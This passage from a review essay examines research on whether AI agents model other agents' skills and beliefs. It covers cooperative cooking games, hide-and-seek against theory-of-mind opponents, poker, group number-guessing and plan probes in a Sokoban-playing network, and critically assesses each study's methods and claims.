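This worked well with simulated partners, but people in Overcooked often didn't follow the single plan that the simulation produced. In 225 recorded games played by 15 people, comparing each guess with several plans gave much better estimates. In Mon-Williams and colleagues' first two experiments, the partners did whichever subtask the agent set, so the agent never had to work out whether a partner couldn't do a subtask or preferred not to.

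### Taking account of what another can see

In *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Labash, Aru and colleagues (2020) trained agents on a task closer to mind-reading than judging a partner's speed is. The task is based on experiments in which a low-ranking chimpanzee got more food when a dominant one couldn't see some of it. In the simulation, the dominant animal doesn't learn. The agent gains 1,000 points for eating food that the dominant animal can't see and loses 1,000 if the dominant animal can see the food.

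The best agent ate the food in 93.4 per cent of cases where eating was safe and left it alone in 99.3 per cent of cases where it wasn't. In three of the four types of agent that Labash and colleagues trained, a linear probe could reliably decode from the network whether the dominant animal saw the food.

But the agent can solve this task with geometry. The dominant animal has a 180-degree field of view and there are no obstacles, so when it faces east, it sees any food that isn't to its west. Labash and colleagues say their agents used simpler cues, and do not claim that the agents reconstruct another's view. They call the result "level 0" perspective taking because the agents needed 20 million steps of training on this one task, whereas chimpanzees and children pass comparable tests without training on them.

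The task also doesn't require belief tracking, since what the dominant animal can see at the moment always decides the reward.

### Predicting a partner's next step

In the most recent Overcooked study, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a recurrent network with many partners in many kitchens, then looked inside it for a prediction of the partner's next action. The network was trained to predict the next state of the game as well as to cook. Predicting the next state partly means predicting what the partner will do, so its partner model arose less spontaneously than the one in Mon-Williams and colleagues' agents.

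The researchers derived a predicted movement (up, down, left, right or stay) by comparing the partner's present position with its position in the predicted state. Accuracy was well above chance for artificial partners and above chance for people, and it was higher for people who scored better. Chance is a low standard, though, because a cook carrying an onion towards a pot is easy to predict without knowing anything about that particular cook.

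A linear classifier predicted from the network's memory whether a partner was at an early, middle or late stage of its own training, which is evidence that the network distinguishes between partners. The classifier became more accurate as the episode went on. It used the activity at single time steps, so averaging over time can't explain the improvement. When the researchers applied it to games with people, its output loosely followed how experienced the players said they were.

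The agent also acted differently in the same situation depending on how well trained its partner was. In one example, it holds an onion while one pot contains two onions and a nearer pot contains one. With a well-trained partner, it usually drops the onion in the nearer pot, and Zhang and colleagues infer that it expects the partner to bring the last one. With a poorly trained partner, it tends to walk to the fuller pot and complete that soup itself. Across all five standard kitchens, the differences in its behaviour were larger than shuffling the partner labels would produce.

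This is better evidence than the kitchen agents' probes alone that stored information about a partner's skill affects particular choices. But Zhang and colleagues did not overwrite the stored skill level either, and they say they don't fully understand how next-state prediction helps. They describe the memory as capturing a partner's broad skill level rather than its specific intentions.

Predicting a partner's next step is also different from predicting how the partner would respond to a particular action. Jiang and Wang (2026), in *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, reviewed 113 works on agents that model others and found that their main tests rarely checked whether the agents could predict responses. Only two compared a prediction with a real person's response to an action that the system or the experimenter had chosen. In Overcooked, both cooks move at the same time, so the partner's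 next step can't be a response to the move the agent is making. An experimenter could test whether an agent predicts responses by having it predict what its partner would do after each of two moves, picking one of the moves at random for the agent to make, and comparing the prediction for that move with what the partner then does.

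## Language models playing hide-and-seek against known opponents

The kitchen agents had partners with their own speeds and habits, but those experiments didn't test whether an agent could follow a partner's beliefs. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) tested this in *Beyond Successful Play* with language models, the text-producing networks behind chatbots. The models played a guessing game against programs that keep explicit beliefs about their rival.

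In each round, both players choose one of two places at the same time. The seeker gains 1 point if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ, and the hider's score is the opposite. Each main test of live play consisted of 20 matches of 50 rounds. The prompt gives the language model the rules and all earlier choices, but not the type of opponent.

Before every round, the opponent's program computes a belief, the probability that its rival will choose the first place. It uses this belief to compute its own probability of choosing the first place. Researchers who study people have to estimate such numbers from behaviour, but Xie and colleagues could read them from the program and compare them with what a language model reported. They don't claim that these numbers resemble human mental states.

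### Three levels of opponent

Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau introduced these opponents in 2014 in *Theory of Mind* and used them against human players in *The Social Bayesian Brain*. Similar programs later played against monkeys and apes in *Reading wild minds*, where the animals had to guess which hand held a piece of fruit. The levels, named after theory of mind, differ in what the program assumes about its rival:

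- **ToM0** assumes that its rival has a tendency that changes slowly, and estimates it from the rival's past choices.
- **ToM1** assumes that its rival is a ToM0 player, which tracks ToM1's own past choices.
- **ToM2** assumes that its rival is either a ToM0 or a ToM1 player. As *Social behavioural adaptation in Autism* explains, it has to learn which of the two it faces as well as what that rival believes.

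Suppose a language model is seeking and a program is hiding. In the first three rounds, both choose left, then right, then left, so the seeker wins all three. The levels lead to different reasoning about round 4:

| Program | How it predicts the seeker's next choice | Hides |
|---|---|---|
| ToM0 | The seeker has looked left twice, including last time, so it will probably look left. | Right |
| ToM1 | The program has hidden on the left twice, including last time, so a seeker that tracks this will look left. | Right |
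| ToM2 | A ToM0 seeker would have looked left in round 2 and right in round 3. This seeker did the opposite, as a ToM1 seeker would, because it expects the program to avoid the place it last searched. It will look right. | Left |

ToM0 and ToM1 make the same choice here, but they would differ if the program had hidden on the right in round 3. ToM0 would still hide on the right, while ToM1 would predict a search there and hide on the left.

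The example leaves out the probabilities. The real programs combine all their evidence, so three rounds would only partly shift ToM2's estimate of its rival. They also choose the better option usually, but not always. The seeker might also be alternating between left and right, in which case ToM2 would be wrong to classify it as a ToM1 player but would still predict round 4 correctly.

### How to win without a good forecast

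Xie and colleagues divide a decision into steps. The player uses the history of play to forecast the opponent's next choice, finds the best response to that forecast, then acts and receives a payoff. If the opponent has a 60 per cent chance of choosing left, a seeker should choose left and a hider should choose right. Either one then gains an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points per round.

A seeker would look left and earn the same payoff whether it put the chance of left at 51 or 99 per cent, because left is the more likely side under both forecasts. Payoff therefore doesn't measure how accurate the forecast was.

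An agent can even win without predicting its opponent's moves. One of the simpler opponents uses win-stay, lose-shift, repeating its choice after a win and changing it after a loss. A hider that follows this rule strictly always chooses the place the seeker didn't search in the previous round, because it stays there if it won and moves there if it lost. A seeker that alternates between the two places will therefore find it in every round after the first.

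In one set of 20 matches against this opponent, Qwen2.5-72B, the largest model in an openly available family, scored exactly 48 points in every match (49 wins and one loss). Alternating after a wrong first guess would produce this score, though that doesn't prove the model was alternating. Against ToM2, the same model averaged −13.0 as seeker and −16.1 as hider. Choosing by coin toss earns zero on average against any opponent, so ToM2 must have exploited a pattern in the model's choices.

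In one test, requiring the models to state the opponent's strategy, its next choice and the best response before acting did not reliably help. It raised GPT-5.4's payoff against ToM2 by 9.0 points as hider, with no clear change as seeker. But Qwen2.5-32B's payoff against win-stay, lose-shift fell by 26.8 points as seeker and 31.9 as hider, although the prompts in that comparison also differed in other ways.

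The written steps didn't always fit together either. Untrained Qwen2.5-7B always acted on the best response it had written down, but as seeker, that response matched its own forecast in only 394 of 1,000 decisions. (Whether written reasoning drives a model's action at all is a separate question.)

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, found that a language model could choose well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma without a good model of its opponent. They ran 250 games with a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model against five kinds of opponent. When the opponent chose at random, the model identified it in only 26 per cent of rounds, barely above the 20 per cent expected from guessing. Yet it gave the best action a probability of 87 per cent, because the best action was to defect and the model tended to defect when unsure.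 That tendency hurt it against tit-for-tat, where cooperation is best, and the probability it gave the best action fell from 71 per cent before it reasoned to 35 per cent afterwards.

### Better play after training

Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 9,600 decisions from its earlier matches. Each example paired a history with the action that would have won the next round. After this training, the model's average score against ToM2 rose from −13.5 to +2.3 points as seeker and from −14.4 to −1.2 as hider.

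A payoff of −13.5 means winning about 18 rounds in 50, and +2.3 means winning about 26, so the model went from losing badly to performing at about chance level. It may have learned something about ToM2, but becoming harder to predict would be enough to produce most of the gain. Against GPT-5.4, which it had not trained against, the same model scored +1.9 as seeker and −14.7 as hider, so whatever it had learned didn't transfer well.

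To find out what such training does to forecasts and beliefs, the researchers used recorded matches, where a model's answers can't change what happens next. They measured mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the reported and true probabilities. The standard for comparison was a constant guess of 50 per cent:

| Model and task | Sample | Model's error | Error of a constant guess |
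|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B trained on actions: forecasts | 60 forecasts, 6 matches | 0.131 | 0.052 |
| The same model: opponent's belief | 60 reports, 6 matches | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained on the opponent's probabilities and told its type: forecasts | 600 forecasts, 60 matches | 0.010 | 0.059 |
| GPT-5.4 without extra training: opponent's belief | 216 reports, 24 matches | 0.027 | 0.013 |

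The model in the top two rows was trained separately from the one whose seeker payoff rose to +2.3, on examples that also included the opponent's strategy and next choice. Its payoffs improved in both roles too, but the researchers could not fully verify that the version they probed was the one that played. The contrast between good play and poor forecasts therefore comes from related models rather than a single network.

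The forecasting task also differed from live play. The model answered with a single digit for the opponent's choice, and the researchers used the probability it gave each digit as its forecast. An overconfident model would score badly on this measure even if it favoured the right choice. But overconfidence doesn't fully explain the results, because the forecasts of all four versions of the model tended to move in the opposite direction to the true probabilities within a match. The model gave its beliefs as a decimal number, and its error was only slightly larger than that of the constant guess. These results are a reason not to infer belief tracking from better play, but six matches are too few to measure the gap precisely.

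A third method trained Qwen2.5-7B's forecasts directly on the opponent's true choice probabilities. When the prompt included the opponent's type and settings, the model's error fell well below that of the constant guess, as the table shows. But on another 60 matches, removing that information raised its error from 0.012 to 0.052.

Xie and colleagues then continued the training with the information missing from half the examples. When tested without the information, the resulting model had an error about 32 per cent lower than a model that always had it in training (0.034, down from 0.049). The forecasts improved for ToM1 and ToM2 but got worse for ToM0, and for ToM2 they were still not clearly better than a constant guess. Training can evidently teach a model to infer more from the history, but they haven't tested whether the better forecasts improve play.

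### Using a belief and inferring one

GPT-5.4, a much more capable model than Qwen2.5-7B, was also better at using an opponent's belief than at inferring it. In one experiment, Xie and colleagues had it make 54 decisions from six recorded matches. It chose the best action in 36 cases (66.7 per cent) when it worked from its own estimate of the opponent's belief, and in 52 cases (96.3 per cent) when the prompt supplied the true belief.

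GPT-5.4 made worse choices with beliefs taken from other matches than with its own estimates. The improvement from supplied beliefs therefore depended on their content, not just on the prompt containing a number labelled as a belief.

However, using a correct statement of the opponent's belief takes little reasoning. If a hider believes that the seeker will look left, the hider will probably go right, so the seeker should look right. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that such a simple rule could explain the improvement. The experiment doesn't show that GPT-5.4 represents the opponent's belief internally when nobody supplies it.

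Without that help, GPT-5.4's belief reports in the separate set of 24 matches had about twice the error of a constant guess. A constant guess is hard to beat here because the opponents' beliefs were typically only about 11 percentage points from 50 per cent. Asking GPT-5.4 to report the belief before forecasting did not clearly improve its forecasts, which had an error of 0.059 with the report and 0.064 without it.

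When given the opponent's exact rules and starting values, GPT-5.4 updated its own earlier results round by round and came within 0.001 of the true choice probability in 52 of 54 cases, so the calculation itself was not the main obstacle. The recorded matches also contained enough information for better forecasts, because another predictor had an error of 0.019 from the same observations, although it had been trained on similar matches and GPT-5.4 had not. Several opponents can fit the same ten rounds, so even an ideal observer might not recover the exact belief.

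GPT-5.4 used a medium level of reasoning in these tests but none in the live matches, so its belief reports and live payoffs come from different reasoning settings. The live matches also included Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, Qwen3.6, Llama 3.3, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS-20B. Larger models did not consistently do better against ToM2. OpenAI has released newer models than GPT-5.4, but there appear to be no published results for them on this benchmark.

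### Poker agents with notebooks

*Readable Minds* (Lin and Hou, 2026), a study of poker, reached a more favourable conclusion about language models' ability to model opponents. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 played 20 sessions of Texas Hold'em, each up to 100 hands long. In half the sessions, the agents could keep notes in a file between hands. They received advice on poker strategy in half of the sessions with notes and half of those without.

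Lin and Hou rated the agents' opponent models on a scale from 0 to 5, which is not the same as the levels in hide-and-seek. A remark such as "aggressive player" counts as level 2, a prediction of what an opponent does in a particular situation as level 3, and a note about how the opponent sees the agent writing it as level 5. Agents with notes typically reached level 3 and sometimes level 5, while all ten sessions without notes scored 0. Lin and Hou conclude that memory is necessary and sufficient for this behaviour to emerge.

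The ratings can't support that conclusion, because they were based on the note files and the other agents were told not to create any. An agent without a file would score 0 even if it tracked its opponents carefully while playing. Lin and Hou mention this difference in instructions as a limitation and suggest asking agents to reflect on opponents without letting them save their reflections. They also describe the opponent models as arising without prompting, but the agents with notes but no strategy advice were told to track their opponents.

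The ratings therefore measure description rather than play. There is also some evidence about play. Agents with notes followed a standard cautious strategy in 67 per cent of their opening decisions, compared with 79 per cent for agents with strategy advice but no notes. But keeping notes could change how an agent plays even if the notes were wrong.

The best test of inference is whether the notes were accurate. Of 56 descriptions of opponents, 55.4 per cent pointed in the right direction, which was not reliably better than chance. But stronger descriptions tended to be of players whose behaviour was further from the average, so the notes probably contained some real information. The opponents were also copies of the same model, so there were few lasting differences for an agent to discover.

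### Programs fitted to rock-paper-scissors

In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026), four language models played rock-paper-scissors against the same 15 programs that 411 people had faced in an earlier study. Each model played 20 games of 300 rounds against each program. Against programs with fixed patterns, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than people, mainly because they started exploiting the patterns sooner. GPT OSS 120B did worse than people, and its win rate fell as the games went on.

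To explain the difference, the researchers used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve their score. The score rewarded simplicity and accurate prediction of a player's choices. The simplest program that fitted people well counts how often the opponent has played each move. The corresponding programs for the two Gemini models keep a table of how often each move follows each previous move, and GPT 5.1's program keeps a larger table.

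If an opponent always plays paper after rock, a table of which moves follow which will reveal this, but a simple count of its moves may not. The fitted programs therefore plausibly explain the higher win rates. However, they only predict the opponent's next move. None accounts for the possibility that the opponent is modelling the player in return, so they all correspond to a player that treats its opponent as unsophisticated.

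The study measures play and infers the player's method from it. A program can predict choices well even if it works differently from the player, as the imitators of planning in the two-step task showed. Wang and colleagues make the same point and treat their programs as hypotheses that researchers could test by examining the models' internal activity.

In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) also inferred strategies, such as tit-for-tat, from the choices of older models, using a classifier. They call the inferred strategy a "behavioural intention", but define it as a rule that links past play to the next action. A cached policy also provides such a rule.

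### Better results for GPT-5

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence of adaptation to an opponent's level. In the paper's version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 played 40 rounds against each of three opponents, at levels 0, 1 and 2. It scored higher than people did against all three. GPT-5 did better against higher-level opponents, while people did slightly worse.

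The researchers fitted a model of changing beliefs to the players' choices. According to that model, GPT-5 usually adjusted correctly, to one level above its opponent. But these beliefs are estimated from GPT-5's choices, not from its reports or internal activity. How often a player adjusted correctly was not reliably related to its score.

Another experiment by Sohail and colleagues shows why payoff and prediction should be measured separately. Models played an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. Asking Gemini 2.0 Flash to predict the employer's choice before making its own raised its average payoff by more than half, but its predictions were correct less often than chance. Groups of players that changed their choices more often tended to earn more. The prompt may therefore have helped by making the model vary its choices more, rather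 than by improving its predictions.

Here too, a model can fit an agent's choices better than the alternatives and still describe them poorly. When DeepSeek played without the prompt to predict, a reward-learning program fitted its choices better than the alternatives did. But when the researchers simulated that program, it chose to work about 66 per cent of the time, while DeepSeek had worked in only 1.4 per cent of rounds.

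GPT-5's success doesn't directly contradict GPT-5.4's poor belief reports. GPT-5 could adapt over 40 rounds of play, while GPT-5.4 had to state a probability from at most nine completed rounds of someone else's match. A model might also respond well to an opponent's pattern without being able to state the opponent's belief as a probability.

To separate these abilities, Xie and colleagues propose games in which different opponents behave alike at first but later require different responses from a player that understands their beliefs. In the three-round example, ToM0 and ToM1 would both hide on the right next. A seeker that knew it faced ToM0 would predict later choices from its own past searches, while one that knew it faced ToM1 would predict them from the program's past hiding places.

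## Groups of language models guessing a hidden total

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) studied groups of language models that, unlike the hide-and-seek players, could not see one another's choices. Each agent proposes a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. After each round, every agent receives the same message, either "too high" or "too low". The agents don't know how many others are in the group. Even so, some groups develop what looks like a division of labour, in which certain members keep guessing lower than the rest.

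### What feedback alone can do

Suppose that ten agents all start at 25 and the target is 200. Each agent moves in the direction the feedback calls for, by 8 the first time and then by 4, 2 and 1:

| Round | Each agent's guess | Total | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 250 | Too high |
| 2 | 17 | 170 | Too low |
| 3 | 21 | 210 | Too high |
| 4 | 19 | 190 | Too low |
| 5 | 20 | 200 | Correct |

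An agent can follow this rule without knowing that it belongs to a group. The rule is a form of feedback control, as in Pong, but the controlled quantity is the group's total instead of the distance between paddle and ball, and the agents sense only the direction of the error.

If all ten agents keep moving by 8, the total swings between 250 and 170 forever. Different step sizes can break the swing. For example, if eight agents stay at 25 and the other two each move by 5, the total goes 250, 240, 230, 220, 210, 200. Each agent is following a fixed rule, but an observer might think that eight members are holding back so that two specialists can make the adjustment.

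In this case, a step of 1 for everybody would work just as well, because it also moves the total by 10. Agents must guess differently from one another when the target isn't a multiple of the group's size. On the project page, Riedl (2026) gives the example of ten agents and a target of 55. If everyone guesses 5, the total is 50, and if everyone guesses 6, it is 60, so identical agents go back and forth between the two. The group would reach 55 if five agents guessed 6 and the other five guessed 5.

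People can solve this game too. Roberts and Goldstone (2011), in *Adaptive Group Coordination and Role Differentiation*, tested 106 students in 18 groups of 2 to 17 members. The students shrank their steps by 1.55 on average when the feedback changed direction and by 0.11 when it didn't. Simulated agents that shrank their steps only when the feedback changed direction took 10.29 rounds on average, compared with 10.51 for the students. Agents that shrank their steps regardless of the feedback took 12.00.

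Large groups of students finished sooner when their members differed more in how strongly they reacted. In each large group, at least one student expected the group to overreact and moved the opposite way to compensate. Roberts and Goldstone's analysis indicates that the groups would have finished sooner without this compensation.

The simulation shows that a simple rule is enough to match the students' speed, but not that the students used it. Many members of large groups said they had stopped adjusting near the target because they assumed someone else would adjust. Goldstone, Andrade-Lotero and colleagues (2023) therefore suggest in *The Emergence of Specialized Roles Within Groups* that coordination concerns beliefs about who will do what, with roles emerging when members complement what they expect others to do.

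### Shared information and synergy

Ten agents that react to the same message will move together even if none of them takes account of the others. To tell this apart from coordination, Riedl used partial information decomposition, a method that divides what several sources reveal about something into different kinds of information. The amounts are in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. With two sources, there are three kinds:

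- **Redundant information** is available from either source. If two agents both lower their guesses after "too high", either one's move reveals what the message was, and the other's move adds nothing.
- **Unique information** is available from only one source. If one agent follows the feedback and the other always guesses 25, only the first one's moves reveal the message.
- **Synergy** is information available only from the combination. Suppose two agents each toss a coin to choose between 0 and 1, and the question is whether their total is odd. One guess alone leaves the chances at 50 per cent, but the two together settle the question, so they carry one bit of synergy.

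Most cases are mixtures, and researchers disagree about how to divide them. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) consider an outcome that occurs only if two coins both land heads. Together the coins provide 0.811 bits about the outcome, and Riedl and Rosas's method counts 0.311 of those bits as synergy. A simpler method, which Riedl also applied to the guessing game, sets the redundant part equal to the smaller of the amounts that each coin provides alone. Each coin alone provides 0.311 bits, so this method leaves 0.5 bits of synergy.

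In the guessing game, the sources are the agents' current guesses, and the researcher measures how well they predict the next round. The first measure is how much information about two agents' next pair of guesses is available only by combining their current guesses. The second is how well three agents' current guesses together predict the group's next error. The third is how much better that prediction is than one made from the best two of the three guesses.

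With only a few rounds of data, such measures can come out positive by chance, so Riedl compared them with shuffled data. Suppose agent A guesses 30, 29, 30, 29 and agent B guesses 10, 11, 10, 11, for a total of 40 every round. Randomly swapping the two guesses within each round keeps every total the same, but A is no longer always the high guesser. Shifting B's sequence by one round keeps each agent's own pattern, but the totals become 41, 39, 41, 39. A measure that drops after the swap depended on which agent made which guess, while one that drops after the shift depended on how the agents' guesses lined up from round to round.

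But agents that merely react to the same message also change their guesses together, and a shift would disrupt that too. Riedl therefore added a comparison with simulated agents that all perform binary search, always guessing the midpoint of the range the feedback has left open. Groups of these identical agents generally succeed only when the target is divisible by the group size. Subtracting the simulated agents' behaviour from the recorded guesses removes what this kind of feedback-following would produce.

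### Six hundred groups of ten

The main experiment used 600 groups of ten copies of GPT-4.1, a model from OpenAI, with 200 groups in each of three conditions:

- In the **plain** condition, the prompt contained the rules, the history of the agent's own guesses and the feedback, and advice to use binary search.
- In the **persona** condition, each agent also received a character description, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer who is fond of classical music.
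- In the third condition, agents with personas also received an instruction to think step by step about what others might guess, consider what roles they might be playing, and adjust so as to complement the group. Riedl calls this a theory-of-mind prompt.

Success rates did not differ significantly across the three conditions, but the agents' behaviour did. Stable differences between group members were more common with personas than without, and most common when the instruction was added. Three agents' guesses together also predicted the group's next error better with the instruction than in either other condition. Riedl concludes that the instruction turned groups into integrated units whose members had complementary roles and were aligned on a shared goal.

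The results for synergy are much less consistent. In his main tests, Riedl found evidence of it in all three conditions when he combined the groups. But on the measure based on the group's total error, only about 3.5 per cent of individual groups had a significant result, fewer than the 5 per cent expected by chance. Synergy between pairs was significant in 37 per cent of plain groups and 44 per cent of persona groups, but in only 18 per cent of groups with the instruction. A third agent also added less to the best pair in groups with the instruction than in plain groups.

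The choice of baseline could reverse the result. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three bins instead of two and removed steady trends over time, he found synergy between pairs in the plain and persona conditions but not in the condition with the instruction. When he instead subtracted the behaviour of the binary searchers, only groups with the instruction showed synergy. Riedl prefers the second comparison because it controls more strictly for feedback-following, and he attributes the conflict to sparse data. He may be right, but then the claim that the instruction produced synergy depends heavily on one baseline. The project page describes both main measures of emergence as significantly elevated in the instruction condition, which is more than these results support.

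Riedl also found that groups with both more redundancy and more synergy in the first ten rounds succeeded more often, though neither measure predicted success on its own. This is a correlation, because Riedl assigned the prompts but not the levels of synergy. The instruction's estimated effect on success through increased synergy fell just short of statistical significance.

The instruction did little for success in other models either:

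| Model | Plain | Persona | Persona and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.5% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3-235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

Personas raised the success rate in all four models. Adding the instruction to the personas raised it further only in Llama-3.1-70B, by 2 percentage points. With about 100 groups per condition for the larger models, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones might respond differently.

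Groups of Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, mostly got stuck swinging between too high and too low. Riedl suggests that the model lacked the ability to reason about others, and reports that it did significantly worse with the instruction than with the plain prompt (p = 0.007). But if each condition had 200 groups, as with GPT-4.1, the success rates correspond to 11 successes with the instruction and 21 with the plain prompt, and a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.1. The reported p-value fits the comparison with the persona condition instead.

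Qwen3 failed differently. It writes out long reasoning before answering, and this reasoning often repeated itself. A typical agent noted that 8 had been too low and 9 too high, then reread the instructions without concluding that the others must have changed their guesses. Other agents did consider this but couldn't decide what the others would do next. Riedl got the groups to succeed by telling agents to repeat their last guess if they re-evaluated it more than once. Besides reducing the repetitive reasoning, this may have helped because the total swings less when agents keep the same guess.

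### Models of the others, or steadier and more varied steps?

Some of GPT-4.1's written reasoning refers to the other agents. In one group, an agent chose 8 to cover the lower part of the range in case someone else picked 9 or 10. But the agents never see each other's guesses, so they can't learn what any particular member is like. At most, an agent could form an expectation about the others as a whole, such as that they will overreact, and revise it when repeating its own guess brings different feedback. Riedl did not measure such expectations or compare them with what the others did, as Xie and colleagues did with their opponents' known beliefs.

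Steadier and more varied guessing could explain much of the change without any such expectation. Agents with different personas may start from different guesses and react more or less strongly, and an agent told to complement the group may adjust more cautiously. Variety can help even when it is random. Raising GPT-4.1's temperature from 0 to 1, which makes its output more random, increased the odds of success by about 50 per cent in 7,150 preliminary groups, which had neither personas nor the instruction.

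The instruction most clearly improved prediction of the group's next error, but that error can be predictable without useful coordination, because a group that swings regularly is predictable too. Three agents' guesses predicted the next error significantly in 15.8 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B groups, most of which failed, but in only 2 per cent of GPT-4.1 groups.

Riedl argued that the synergy doesn't come only from agents adjusting at different speeds. Agents also differed in their average guess, and some synergy remained after he removed trends and the behaviour of simulated binary searchers. This is good evidence for lasting differences between agents, but an agent can habitually guess high without modelling the others. The simulated searchers were also identical, so subtracting their behaviour can't remove the effects of independent agents with different habits.

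Riedl and Rosas defend the method by arguing that researchers often call a group "more than the sum of its parts" without a criterion that others could test. They propose counting a system as emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. They also argue that simpler measures can fail to distinguish agents that all do the same thing from agents that complement one another. This is a reasonable case for using the decomposition to describe what a group does.

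They also say that the theory doesn't determine what to count as a part, which outcome to predict, how far ahead to look or how to define redundancy. Researchers have to rule out shared cues and patterns that merely persist over time. Complex joint behaviour need not come from an equally complex mechanism, and synergy in recorded data isn't enough by itself to identify a cause. Because Riedl assigned the prompts at random, the experiment can show that a prompt changed the groups' behaviour. But the third prompt differed from the second in several ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

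Riedl and Rosas group the experiment with cases in which one component "accesses another's internal state", but nothing in the game gives an agent such access. The main measures also extend only one round ahead, so they provide no evidence that any agent plans a sequence of guesses.

The most useful addition would be a condition that reproduces the step sizes without mentioning other agents. An experimenter could record the starting guesses and step sizes of agents that received the instruction, then use those values in simple programs. The programs would change their guesses only in the direction the feedback indicates and take smaller steps when that direction reverses. If groups of these programs scored as high on the same measures and succeeded as often, the results would give no reason to think the instruction had produced models of other agents. Language models could also play in this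 condition, with personas and a prompt that specifies the step sizes.

If the programs fell short, the instruction would have contributed something more, though perhaps only the step-by-step reasoning it asks for. The experimenter could then give an agent the same history twice, telling it once that the others will keep their guesses fixed and once that nine others will adjust as it does. An agent that takes account of the others should change its guess much less in the second case. This would test whether the agent can use a description of the others. To find out whether it forms one unprompted, the experimenter would have to compare its expectations with their actual guesses.

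## A puzzle-solving network that plans without a built-in planner

In the guessing game, a group can correct a bad guess in the next round, so it has little need to think several rounds ahead. In the puzzle game Sokoban, some mistakes are permanent. The player walks around a small walled grid and has to push four boxes onto four targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square, and the player can't pull it back.

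A wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable dozens of moves before the player notices. A box pushed against an outer wall can slide along it but can't be moved away from it. If no target lies along that wall, the player has already lost, but may still place the other three boxes before finding out. If one target does lie there, the push is safe only if no other box needs that target.

### A network that does better when it waits

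In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a model-free network on up to 900,000 Sokoban levels. The network earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 point for each box it put on a target. It lost 1 point for moving a box off a target and a small amount for every step.

The core of the network is a stack of three recurrent layers. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board and updates them using the numbers for that square and its neighbours. The network runs through the stack three times before each move and keeps its memory from one move to the next. It has no simulator and no search procedure.

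After a billion training steps, the network solved 99 per cent of new levels. An agent with a built-in procedure for simulating future moves solved 84 per cent in the same set-up. The network had trained on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by only 3.5 per cent on levels with seven.

Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour rather than by mechanism. They expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from relatively little data and make good use of extra thinking time. To test the last of these, they made the network stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. On medium-difficulty levels, which a simpler network had failed to solve in ten attempts, waiting raised the success rate by about 5 per cent. A recurrent network whose memory was a single list, with no separate place for each square, did not improve with the extra time.

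Waiting could help for reasons other than planning. The network starts each level with an empty memory, and detailed information spreads across the board only about one square at a time. A few extra passes might let information about a distant wall reach the squares around a box, where it could trigger a stored habit. A network that had learned to imitate a planner's choices could also satisfy much of the behavioural definition, and Guez and colleagues ask whether a definition should exclude such a network. Bush and colleagues' definition excludes it unless it forms and evaluates plans internally, so they examined the puzzle-solving network's internal workings.

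### Reading a plan from each square

The first step in their procedure is to guess what a plan would consist of and to probe for it. Bush and colleagues trained a network of the same design and asked two questions about every square of the board:

- Will the agent step onto this square later, and if so, from which direction will it next arrive?
- Will the agent push a box off this square later, and if so, in which direction will the next one go?

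Each question has five possible answers: the four directions and "never". The correct answers depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could label the positions in a game only after the game had finished. The main probes each have 160 adjustable weights and use only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for the square in question.

The right answer for most squares is "never", so a probe that always gave that answer would usually be right. The researchers therefore used F1 scores, which are high only if a probe finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms, and averaged them over the five answers. On both questions and in all three layers, the probes scored far higher than baseline probes that read the raw board. Letting a probe also see the eight surrounding squares helped the baseline a lot but barely helped the probes on the network, so the network had apparently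 already gathered the relevant information at each square.

This baseline is fairly low, because one square of the raw board shows little more than whether it contains a wall, a box, a target or the agent. The comparison shows that the probe didn't work out the route from local clues, but the network could still have fixed habits.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar probes on their own copy of the network, using hard levels that greedy play can't solve. The probes' F1 scores were 86.4 per cent for box pushes and 72.3 per cent for the agent's own steps. The box probe correctly predicted over 90 per cent of pushes 50 steps before they happened.

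### Watching the plan form

The second step is to track how the decoded plan changes over time. Bush and colleagues drew the probes' outputs on the board as arrows, which usually formed routes from boxes to targets. From one internal pass to the next, some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, often several at once. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra passes, the arrows matched its later moves increasingly well.

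In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues examined levels that the network solved with a six-step wait but not without one. Without the wait, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early. Much of the benefit of waiting came from giving the plan time to develop before the network made a push it couldn't undo.

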